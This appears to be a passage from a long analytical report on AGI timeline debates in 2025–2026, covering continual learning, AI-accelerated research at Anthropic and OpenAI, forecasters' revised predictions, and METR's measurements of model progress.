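Patel had criticized this approach in his essay of 2 December 2025. He was puzzled that people who expected AGI soon were also enthusiastic about RL on checkable tasks. Companies were paying for environments that taught models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that if models would soon learn on the job, there was no point in teaching them these skills beforehand, and that if they would not, AGI was not close.

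He thought robotics showed the problem most clearly. A person can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little practice, so the hardware is good enough for useful work. Yet companies have to go into a thousand homes to collect data on folding laundry.

Patel accepted that for common tools such as browsers, it is more efficient for a company to teach a skill once and copy it to every user than to have each copy learn it again. But he thought most jobs depend on skills too local to be worth training for. At a dinner, a biologist had described looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that this was a textbook image-classification problem and easy to train for. Patel thought this missed the point, because her laboratory prepares slides in its own way and next week she will have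 a different small task. In his view, human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each such task.

In February he asked Amodei why companies bothered to teach models to use Slack if models could learn so well from a prompt. Amodei, who said he could speak only for Anthropic, replied that the company wanted enough variety in training for the model to generalize and was not trying to cover every skill.

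Patel's dilemma leaves out the possibility that companies don't know which half is true. Suppose a company thinks human-like learning could arrive in two years or in ten. Either way, a model with spreadsheet skills would bring in revenue in the meantime, which would pay for chips. Buying RL tasks is therefore reasonable for a company that expects AGI fairly soon but isn't sure.

### A long prompt in place of experience

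Amodei doubted that an inability to learn on the job was holding back coding agents. He said Claude Code users rarely complained that the model lacked a year's experience at their company. A new programmer may need six months to learn a large codebase, whereas the model reads it into its prompt.

Patel replied that programming is unusual because the codebase is a written record of most of what a newcomer has to learn. He had used models for simpler work, such as picking the best clips from a transcript. He rated them seven out of ten at it, but said he still hired people because he could help them improve. His video editors spend months learning his taste and what his audience likes.

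Amodei thought a model could do the editors' job in one to three years, though he called this a hunch with even odds. It would read the edit history, watch earlier interviews, read what viewers wrote about them, and ask Patel and his staff questions. Models would first have to become reliable at using a computer. He recalled that scores on OSWorld, a test of this skill, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months.

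He also argued that a million tokens is a lot of experience, worth days or weeks of human learning. This may be an underestimate, since Patel later estimated that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens while growing up, or roughly a million a month. At that rate, six months on the job would come to between 5 and 6 million tokens. Storing them at the 320 kilobytes per token that Patel gave for Llama 3 would take about 1.8 terabytes of fast memory for one user. The count also includes only words, while a video editor learns mostly from pictures.

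Patel pointed out that the maximum prompt length had grown from 2,000 tokens with GPT-3 to 128,000 with GPT-4 Turbo, but had not grown much in the two years since. He added that people found models got worse at using longer prompts. Amodei said the remaining problems were ones of engineering, and that quality suffers when a company trains a model on short prompts and then sells it for use with long ones. He admitted that he no longer followed the details.

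Pachocki went further than Amodei and saw in-context learning as the route to continual learning. He said he was a little confused by the new interest in continual learning, because the excitement about GPT-3 had come from its ability to learn from examples in a prompt, and OpenAI used RL partly to make models better at that. He also told companies that they would need less data to write a good prompt than to do their own RL.

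This disagreement was partly about terminology. Sutton and Karpathy wanted AI systems to retain what they learn after a session ends. Hassabis agreed with them that putting more of a user's data in the prompt would not be enough. Amodei was the least certain of the three company leaders. He said existing methods "may just be enough" for his "country of geniuses", but added, "I don't know for sure." He saw a good chance that Anthropic or another company would solve continual learning within a year or two, and thought AI could earn trillions of dollars without it.

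### Leaving the missing piece to AI

If the companies are wrong about prompts, they can still hope that AI will help them find a better way for models to learn. At Davos, Amodei described a loop in which models good at programming and AI research help build the next model, which is better at both. Hassabis thought the field would need continual learning and world models (models of how the physical world behaves) if this loop did not produce AGI by itself.

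The loop had hardly begun when they spoke. In February, Amodei estimated that coding models made Anthropic's work as a whole 15 to 20% faster, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier. At 20%, a year's progress takes ten months. He expected the effect to keep growing, though he mentioned Amdahl's law, which limits how far it can go. If AI does a share $f$ of the work $k$ times faster, the whole speeds up by

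$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}.$$

When half the time goes to waiting for chips and training runs, even infinitely fast programming only doubles the pace.

Patel doubted that AI was making such a difference. He cited a 2025 trial in which experienced developers believed AI had made them more productive but got about 20% less done with it. He also asked why the company with the best coding model did not pull ahead of the others. Amodei answered that the productivity gain at Anthropic was unambiguous but had until recently been too small to change the companies' ranking.

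OpenAI had made automated research a formal goal. Pachocki said in April 2026 that the company was on track for an AI research intern by that September and a fully automated researcher by March 2028. The intern would carry out a specific idea that a person gave it, while the researcher would work for much longer from a much vaguer request. In July, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. Finding a new way for models to learn also requires original ideas, and Pachocki said only that internal models had come up with some minor but useful ones.

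Patel found this part of the argument "super implausible". He asked how an automated researcher that lacked a child's basic learning abilities could discover the algorithm behind human-like learning, which people had sought for most of a century. He compared the plan to a shopkeeper who loses money on every sale but expects to make it up in volume. He added that a company that only wanted an automated Sutskever would have no reason to teach its models to make a consultant's slides.

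However, a researcher can design a machine that has an ability the researcher lacks, and the ability to learn from few examples is fairly easy to measure. An AI could propose a new learning method, train a small model with it, count how many examples the model needs, and repeat this thousands of times. It is harder to find out which methods still work in a very large model, and those experiments need the chips and training time that Amodei named as limits.

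### What the companies paid for

No one has published a total for spending on RL tasks. Patel, quoting Millidge, says companies pay "billions of dollars" to doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and model answers. The market is large enough that Labelbox, which sells RL tasks and environments, sponsored Patel's interview with Amodei. Patel has therefore earned money from the industry whose product he calls a sign that AGI is not near.

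Patel asked why Anthropic did not buy more computing power if Amodei really expected a country of geniuses within a few years. Amodei answered that he has to reserve data centres a year or two ahead, without knowing how fast revenue will grow. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026, after growing tenfold in each of the previous years. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, but with fivefold annual growth it would reach only $250 billion. If Anthropic ordered $1 trillion worth of computing a year and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, the company would go bankrupt.

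Amodei was fairly sure about the technology and much less sure how quickly customers would pay for it. Large companies have to get a new tool past their lawyers and security staff, so they adopt Claude Code months later than start-ups do. Patel thought this explained little, because an AI as capable as a person should be easier to take on than a new employee, since it can read all of a company's messages in minutes. In his December essay he wrote that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude lower. By Amodei's figures, Anthropic's revenue alone was already within a factor of a few thousand of those earnings. Amodei said that if the country of geniuses existed, "we would know it", and he didn't claim that slow adoption was hiding an AGI.

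Hassabis drew a similar conclusion from the news that ChatGPT might carry advertising. He told Kantrowitz that "actions speak louder than words" and asked why a company that expected AGI soon would bother with ads. But a company with enormous data centre bills needs income whether or not it expects AGI soon. Hassabis was also talking about a competitor, and Google makes most of its money from advertising.

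OpenAI's research budget seems closer to what Sutskever called the age of research than its leaders' talk of scaling would suggest. Chen told Core Memory that the company used more computing power to explore new ideas than to train the models it releases. Every month or two, he and Pachocki ranked about 300 projects. But Pachocki said that OpenAI set aside a large share of its computing power for the methods that scale best, even when smaller projects could use it more efficiently.

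*Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* reports that Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left after its leaders refused his requests for more computing power and staff. According to unnamed people familiar with the dispute, Pachocki disagreed with his scientific approach and thought language models were more promising.

### Companies founded on other methods

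By April 2026 several new companies were working on continual learning, and Pachocki's interviewer mentioned that some people had left OpenAI to pursue it. David Silver, who wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience* with Sutton, had started a company to build agents that learn from experience. Yann LeCun, long the chief AI scientist at Meta, had started a company that works on world models.

LeCun rejects language models more firmly than Sutton does. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported him saying that they are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He wants systems that learn how the world works largely from video and other sensory data, then use that knowledge to plan. Hassabis also wants world models, and regards Google's video generator as a step towards them because it has learned some intuitive physics. But he told Kantrowitz that he disagreed with LeCun's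 view that language models were a dead end. He was sure that large models like today's would be a key component of AGI, and questioned only whether other components would be needed.

Everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in the outcome. Anthropic and OpenAI need investors to believe that more computing power will keep producing better results. The founders of the new companies have far less computing power and need investors to believe that a better idea can win. Hassabis benefits if both views are partly right, and told Kantrowitz that Google DeepMind's large research staff let it pursue scaling and new ideas at the same time.

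## How forecasters changed their timelines

Between summer 2025 and late 2026, forecasters outside the AI companies changed their predicted dates for AGI, some by several years. Three groups published forecasts often enough to compare. The AI Futures Project is a small research organization led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). Metaculus is a site where anyone can enter a forecast, and it combines the entries into a single forecast.

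### What has to arrive

Most of the AI Futures authors' published dates are medians, meaning they think the event is 50% likely to have happened by then. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) define two milestones. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A top-expert-dominating AI, which is what they mean by AGI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Since the summer they have also forecast a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would choose over the world's best human research team working without AI.

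The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a product on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half the expert panel must also agree that it exists. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Together, those answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050 and an overall median closer to 2057.

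Two Metaculus questions use fixed tests to define general AI. For "weakly general" AI, a single system has to hold a convincing conversation, solve pronoun puzzles, do well on school maths exams and learn an old Atari game. The harder question includes robotics. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary, the system must also assemble a detailed model car, pass a much tougher conversation test, and score highly on tests of knowledge and programming.

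| Milestone | Summer 2025 | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | Apr to Aug 2026 | Oct to Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder: replaces a company's programmers (Kokotajlo / Lifland) | – | late 2029 / early 2032 | mid-2028 / mid-2030 | – |
| Superhuman AI researcher: replaces its researchers (Kokotajlo / Lifland) | – | – | end of 2028 / about 2030 | 2027 / 2027 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI: all cognitive work (Kokotajlo / Lifland) | end of 2029 / 2033 | Dec 2030 / Jan 2035 | about mid-2029 / about mid-2033 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
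| Weakly general AI: four fixed tests (Metaculus) | Apr 2027 | Nov 2027 | Aug 2028 | Sep 2027 |
| General AI: fixed tests and robotics (Metaculus) | – | – | Oct 2032 | Nov 2030 |
| AGI as a product, if before 2100 (expert panel / superforecasters) | – | – | 2050 / 2047 | – |

Much of the difference between forecasts comes from how forecasters defined the milestone. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder, which could replace a company's programmers, was more than 20 years earlier than the panel's date for AGI, which would have to outperform good professionals in every office job. An automated coder could arrive long before AGI in that sense. But definitions don't explain the whole gap, because Kokotajlo's date for an AI that matches top experts at nearly everything was also about 20 years earlier than the panel's date for AGI.

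### Revisions that came before the statements

AI Futures is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both worked on the scenario, later pushed back their forecasts for AGI. The timing matters for whether Karpathy and the others persuaded them. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists each revision. Kokotajlo's median went from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2029 in August, then to December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's went from 2031 to 2033 in July, then to 2035 in November. More than half of each man's total shift came before Ord announced the first of the sceptical essays on 19 September.

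They did not cite the sceptics among their reasons either. Lifland attributed the July change partly to corrections to his group's forecasting model, and the November change partly to early results from that model's replacement. Kokotajlo said in November that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. When the new model came out in December, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) wrote in *AI Futures Model* that its improvements had made their median forecast for full coding automation three to five years later, mainly because it better accounted for how AI would speed up AI research. Much of the lengthening therefore had little to do with new evidence about AI or with anyone's opinion of it.

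Forecasters had also begun to take account of disappointing results from RL. In August, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen a reasonable case for very fast progress that year. If companies had scaled up RL with great success, models might already have been succeeding at eight-hour software tasks half the time. Instead, the length of task they could complete was doubling about every 135 days, which was faster than the 185 days of 2024 but not a very large jump. Kokotajlo revised his own timeline in August after talking to Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research.

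The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* moved from April 2027 in August 2025 to 12 November 2027 by 17 November 2025. Sutton, Karpathy and Ord had all spoken by then, but Sutskever had not. The median doesn't show why forecasters changed their estimates, and the release of GPT-5 that August may also have influenced them. A median also tends to move later when nothing happens. If forecasters kept expecting the same wait, the three months between the two dates could account for three of the seven months of change.

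The expert panel moved the other way. In summer 2025 and again nine months later, it rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. If the late-2025 statements lowered expectations, later events had more than offset the drop by spring 2026.

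### Two responses to Karpathy's decade

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked on the *AI 2027* timeline, responded directly to Karpathy's interview. Before the interview, it had already predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as its co-authors thought. In *AI 2027 Project Update*, ddp26 wrote for the company that AI experts would find Karpathy's view a better argument against short timelines than FutureSearch's own. Karpathy therefore gave the company better reasons for a position it already held. ddp26 also questioned whether OpenAI and Anthropic were really investing in automated research.

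Mowshowitz thought a decade was far too long for useful agents, though less unreasonable if by "agent" Karpathy really meant a full AGI. He also disagreed with Karpathy's view that every part of the technology has to improve together, arguing that a company can make up for one weak part by spending more on the others. He expected that a hypothetical model with GPT-3's architecture but modern data and budgets would still be far better than GPT-3.

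He considered the second disagreement more important. Karpathy expected the next ten years of AI research to bring change at about the same rate as the last ten, whereas Mowshowitz thought AI was already speeding up the research. This makes a large difference to the date. Suppose an employable agent needs ten years of work at the 2025 pace, and the pace doubles every two years. The time $T$ it takes is then given by

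$$\int_0^T 2^{t/2}\,dt = 10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = 2\log_2\!\left(1 + 5\ln 2\right) \approx 4.3 \text{ years}.$$

Karpathy could therefore be right about how much work remains, and his timeline could still be wrong by almost six years. The doubling time used here is only an illustration, and nobody had a good measurement of the actual doubling time in October 2025.

Mowshowitz also doubted that continual learning deserved so much attention. He saw sample efficiency as the real difference between people and models. He also thought companies had barely tried to imitate continual learning with better memory and longer prompts, which is a reason to expect workarounds soon, though he did not claim to know which would work.

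### The shift in 2026

Around the turn of the year, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, recorded a video on why so many AI experts had longer timelines than a year before. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) says that opinion had begun to shift back toward shorter timelines by the time he published that video. The causes he lists include models that could finish a day's software work, progress on famous maths problems, Anthropic's report that Claude wrote 80% of its code, and Anthropic's revenue, which was growing at an annualized 8,400%. At that rate, its revenue would equal the whole world's output in 2028. Such growth can't continue for that long, and Wiblin found the evidence as a whole less decisive than it first looks. He counts the gap between tidy tasks and messy real ones among the four biggest open questions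 in AGI forecasting.

In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their predicted date for an automated coder about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute this mostly to measurements. They had assumed that the length of software task a model can do doubles every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo shortened this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the level he thought an automated coder would need, from 80% success on tasks that take a person three years to 80% on tasks that take one year.

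Expert opinion influenced Kokotajlo and colleagues much less. Some company researchers whom they respect kept saying that automated AI research would come sooner than the forecasters expected. The forecasters gave this only a little weight because many other researchers disagreed. They argued that if nobody at the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some did must be weak evidence in its favour.

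While these medians moved earlier, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI moved later, reaching August 2028 in July 2026. The two changes are compatible, because better programming agents are little evidence that one system can pass four unrelated tests. Under the rules of Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, a demonstration or a credible statement from the developers settles the question, and the official date is when the system first became public, even if the judges accept it later. In late October 2026, the Metaculus median was 3 September 2027, but forecasters placed a quarter of the probability before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. They evidently thought a qualifying system might already exist without anyone having confirmed it. A change in this median can therefore reflect doubts about the judging as well as about AI.

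By then, both of the site's medians had moved earlier again. Between July and October, the median for weakly general AI moved almost a year earlier, and the median for general AI nearly two years earlier. The median date for weakly general AI was now almost the same as in November 2025, so the expected wait had shrunk from two years to ten months.

AI Futures tried a more direct method in August. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, as one of three ways to date the automated coder. If uplift is $u$ and the quantity $u-1$ doubles every $d$ months, the time until uplift reaches the required level is

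$$T = d\,\log_2\frac{u_{\text{required}}-1}{u_{\text{now}}-1} = 5\,\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}.$$

The numbers are Kokotajlo's median guesses, and they lead to roughly May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would move the date to November 2027. Lifland and colleagues explain that Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly. Their opinions could account for up to six months of his forecast in this simple version. The surveys also rest on opinion, because employees were estimating their own speed and may have exaggerated it.

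### The METR report

The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR published a report on Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. They estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast as in earlier years, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted this to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then. All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much.

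The size of the change depends on the middle of METR's range. If progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before, AI's share would be a speedup of about 1.2 times, a much less surprising result. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much". Critics also pointed out that METR needs Anthropic's cooperation for access.

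In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought many forecasters were only now correcting for having ignored what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own pace. But the companies profit from such statements, so it was reasonable for forecasters to want an outside estimate first, even an imperfect one.

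*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November essay by the technology writer Ramez Naam, draws the opposite conclusion from data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam finds that AI handles much shorter tasks there than the forecasts assume. His objection applies mainly to forecasts based on benchmark tasks, and less to METR's estimate of how fast a company is progressing.

### What "a decade" means as a probability

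Karpathy and Sutskever gave no probabilities, so forecasters have to supply their own. Karpathy's "about a decade" is most naturally read as a median, since he said he was averaging over his experience. If general intelligence has the same chance of arriving each year, given that it hasn't already, a ten-year median implies a 7% chance within one year and 19% within three. If Karpathy instead thought the middle half of the probability lay between 5 and 20 years, a log-normal distribution gives about 1% within one year and 12% within three.

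On that skewed curve, the most likely moment is only about 3.5 years away, while the median is ten years away. In January 2026, Lifland and colleagues at AI Futures complained that several newspapers had confused the two measures by comparing the most likely year in AI Futures' old forecast with the median of its new one. This made the delay look larger than it was.

Sutskever's "5 to 20 years" is harder to convert into probabilities, because he did not say how likely an outcome outside the range is. If he meant the range to cover the middle 80% of outcomes, his forecast implies a 10% chance that a system able to learn like a person arrives within five years. If he meant the middle 50%, the chance is 25%. The geometric midpoint of his range is ten years (twice 5 and half of 20), but he was forecasting a different system from Karpathy's.

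Hassabis described his timeline in words and also gave a probability, so the two can be compared. His 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade put his median at the near end of his range of five to ten years. By October 2026, he was saying 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He also acknowledged that he used some of his urgent language to get governments and economists to take AGI more seriously, which makes his words a less reliable guide to what he believes.

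Confident forecasts of short timelines have the same problem. Anthropic had predicted very powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that some of the company's wording, such as "we expect", implies a probability above 50%, but that its statements overall are less clear. If Anthropic meant 30%, the absence of such AI by early 2027 would be weak evidence about its judgement.

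Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If the two halves are equal variances, a reader with no reason to prefer one expert would need a range about 40% wider than a typical expert's own to allow for the possibility of trusting the wrong expert.

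A year without AGI is weak evidence for longer timelines over shorter ones. Suppose one forecaster's median is ten years and another's is two, and each assumes that the yearly chance of AGI stays constant. The first forecast implies a 93% chance of no AGI in the next year, and the second implies 71%. A reader who began by trusting both equally should, after a year without AGI, put 57% on the first. Between a ten-year and a twenty-year forecast, the same year would move the reader from 50% to 51% on the longer one.

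Evidence about the pace of progress can do more to show which forecast was better. If Kokotajlo's August forecast gave a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR later estimated, and a rival forecast gave it 40%, then METR's estimate, if known to be correct, would favour the rival by ten to one. Benchmark scores are less useful for this because, as Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out, two people can expect the same scores and still disagree about AGI if only one of them thinks the tests measure progress towards it.

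New data can leave a forecaster less certain. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project said that a year of results should, on average, narrow the range of dates for an automated coder. But if progress was slower than expected, the range could widen, because the remaining probability would spread over more years.

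## What the statements predicted, checked against 2026

The late-2025 statements contain about a dozen testable predictions, though few came with a date. The table shows how each stood in early December 2026. It also includes two later predictions by Ord and Patel.

| Prediction | Author | Deadline | What would count against it | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models keep improving | Sutskever | None | Scores level off despite more spending | Supported |
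| Present methods do not produce a system that learns like a person | Sutskever | None | Such a system, built with the methods of 2025 | Untestable while companies keep their methods secret |
| A hundred times more scale would not transform everything | Sutskever | None | He named no measure | Untestable |
| A system that learns like a person takes 5 to 20 years | Sutskever | 2030 to 2045 | One before 2030, or none by the end of 2045 | Not yet due |
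| Companies grow much more cautious, and rivals cooperate on safety | Sutskever | Once AI feels powerful | Much stronger AI with no change in how companies behave | Supported in part |
| Agents need about a decade before anyone would hire them as interns | Karpathy | About 2035 | Employers prefer them years earlier | Failed for programming, not yet due elsewhere |
| Economic growth stays at about 2% a year | Karpathy | None | A lasting rise well above 2% | Not yet due |
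| Cheap gains from scaling RL end after about one more jump | Ord | None | Company data on what further RL cost and gained | Untestable from outside |
| Progress slows slightly in 2026 and appreciably from 2027 | Ord, early 2026 | 2026 and after | Scores rise as fast as before, or faster | Failed for 2026 on benchmarks, not yet due for 2027 |
| Fewer new abilities surprise the developers | Ord | None | Strong skills far from anything a company trained for | Untestable so far |
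| Better scores on targeted tests mean less for other work | Ord | None | Equal gains on tests and on messy work | Supported |
| Agents that learn from experience outperform language models | Sutton | None | He gave no date and named no task | Untestable for now |
| Demand for human software engineers is higher in 2028 than in 2026 | Patel, June 2026 | 2028 | Lower demand | Not yet due |

### Test scores kept rising

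Progress continued in 2026, although many readers had taken the statements to mean that it would soon stop. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long aское software task can take a skilled human before a model's success rate falls to half. GPT-5 reached about three hours in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Claude Mythos Preview, from a larger family of Anthropic models, then completed some tasks of roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!). That was the upper limit of METR's test, so the model's true horizon may have been longer.

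The figures are a poor guide to how fast progress was. Going from three hours to 12 in six months means doubling every three months, but METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At 5 hours, the doubling time would be about eight months, slightly slower than METR's original estimate of seven. At 66 hours, it would be about six weeks. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

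A tenfold increase in the horizon is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A small improvement in a model therefore raises its horizon a lot within that range. The horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 40 for o1, so much of that early jump took little improvement. The later increase from o1 to Opus 4.6 was entirely above 30 minutes, where longer tasks are harder for AI. That makes the recent progress more impressive than the early jump, and counts against a slowdown.

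METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

The year's most striking results came in mathematics. In October, OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, using an average of three hours of its Pro-level computation per question, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #189*. Mother Jones reported that in November a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have used Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* treats the proof as established and reports that Anthropic cut it from 17.4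 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Mathematics is the subject best suited to RL with verifiable rewards, and Sutton had exempted it from his criticism.

Ord's forecast of a slight slowdown in 2026 therefore looks wrong on these measures, though he had warned that they take little account of cost. An early-2026 essay, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. For a reason similar to Ord's, it predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow cheaply. That may still happen in 2027.

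### The pace inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence against a slowdown, but that evidence is also the hardest to check. The report led forecasters to bring their dates forward. Its main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

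The new rate is about 29 points a year (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*), so the old one was about 15. By Naam's rule of thumb, five points on Epoch's index correspond to a doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. If Anthropic's version uses the same scale, its models' time horizon went from doubling every four months to doubling every two.

The estimated acceleration depends heavily on the method of calculation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors', to explain the lower figure. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from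 catching up with its rivals, which would not speed up the field as a whole.

The data also fit a pattern that dprkay suggested after redrawing METR's chart, in which Anthropic's scores jumped once, when the company moved to the larger Mythos models, and then rose about 1.6 times as fast as before. The faster rise would suggest that progress will stay fast, while a one-off jump would be little help in predicting next year. METR argued that a jump alone does not fit the data, and dprkay's version is consistent with that. Mowshowitz similarly writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that nothing had changed except for a step at Mythos, but that the unreleased models rule out that argument.

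Those unreleased models also explain why estimates kept rising in the autumn. Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, then at about 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR estimated 1.9 by adding newer models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from as early as July had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated R&D risk. METR's researchers had not expected much acceleration. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

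Anthropic's employees reported far larger effects in informal Slack polls in October, estimating that the newest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because a person can work much faster without the whole company doing so. By Amdahl's law, a twelvefold speed-up on 55% of the work would double the overall pace, and a larger one would add little if the other 45% took as long as before.

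Infobae also lists reasons METR gave for doubting its own estimate. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months, which would count against Ord's forecast for 2027. But METR was not confident, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the project.

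METR does not take money from AI companies. But it disclosed that one of the report's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, as Mother Jones notes.

OpenAI published more detailed data two weeks later that showed much less acceleration. According to Mother Jones, its models' rate of improvement on a metric similar to METR's had increased only slightly. Together, the two companies' figures suggest that progress in 2026 was at least as fast as before, but they don't establish whether it was much faster.

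### Research tasks and messy work

OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* also covers how often agents finish real research tasks on their own. On tasks that take a person two to four hours, they succeeded 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March.

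That is fast progress, but less than METR's benchmark implied. A model with a 16-hour horizon should complete a four-hour software task well over half the time, but agents inside OpenAI were still failing most of them. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and broken tools. The benchmark trend implies tasks 41 times as long at Google and 33 times as long at OpenAI.

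Part of that gap comes from how METR times its tasks. It times skilled programmers who are new to the task, and a specialist might finish up to ten times as fast. Correcting for the full factor of ten would still leave a three- to fourfold gap. Naam finds that the gap at 80% success grew between June and October. If so, agents have improved more at tasks they sometimes complete than at tasks they complete reliably.

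OpenAI's breakdown by type of work only partly fits the common explanation that RL works where a program can check the result. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 35% of those that involved launching one. They succeeded at only 25% of the tasks that involved writing code for the software that runs OpenAI's models, although code is the usual example of work that RL improves. Such code has to fit into a large existing system, which may matter more than whether anyone can write a test for it.

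METR's new tasks test judgement more directly. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

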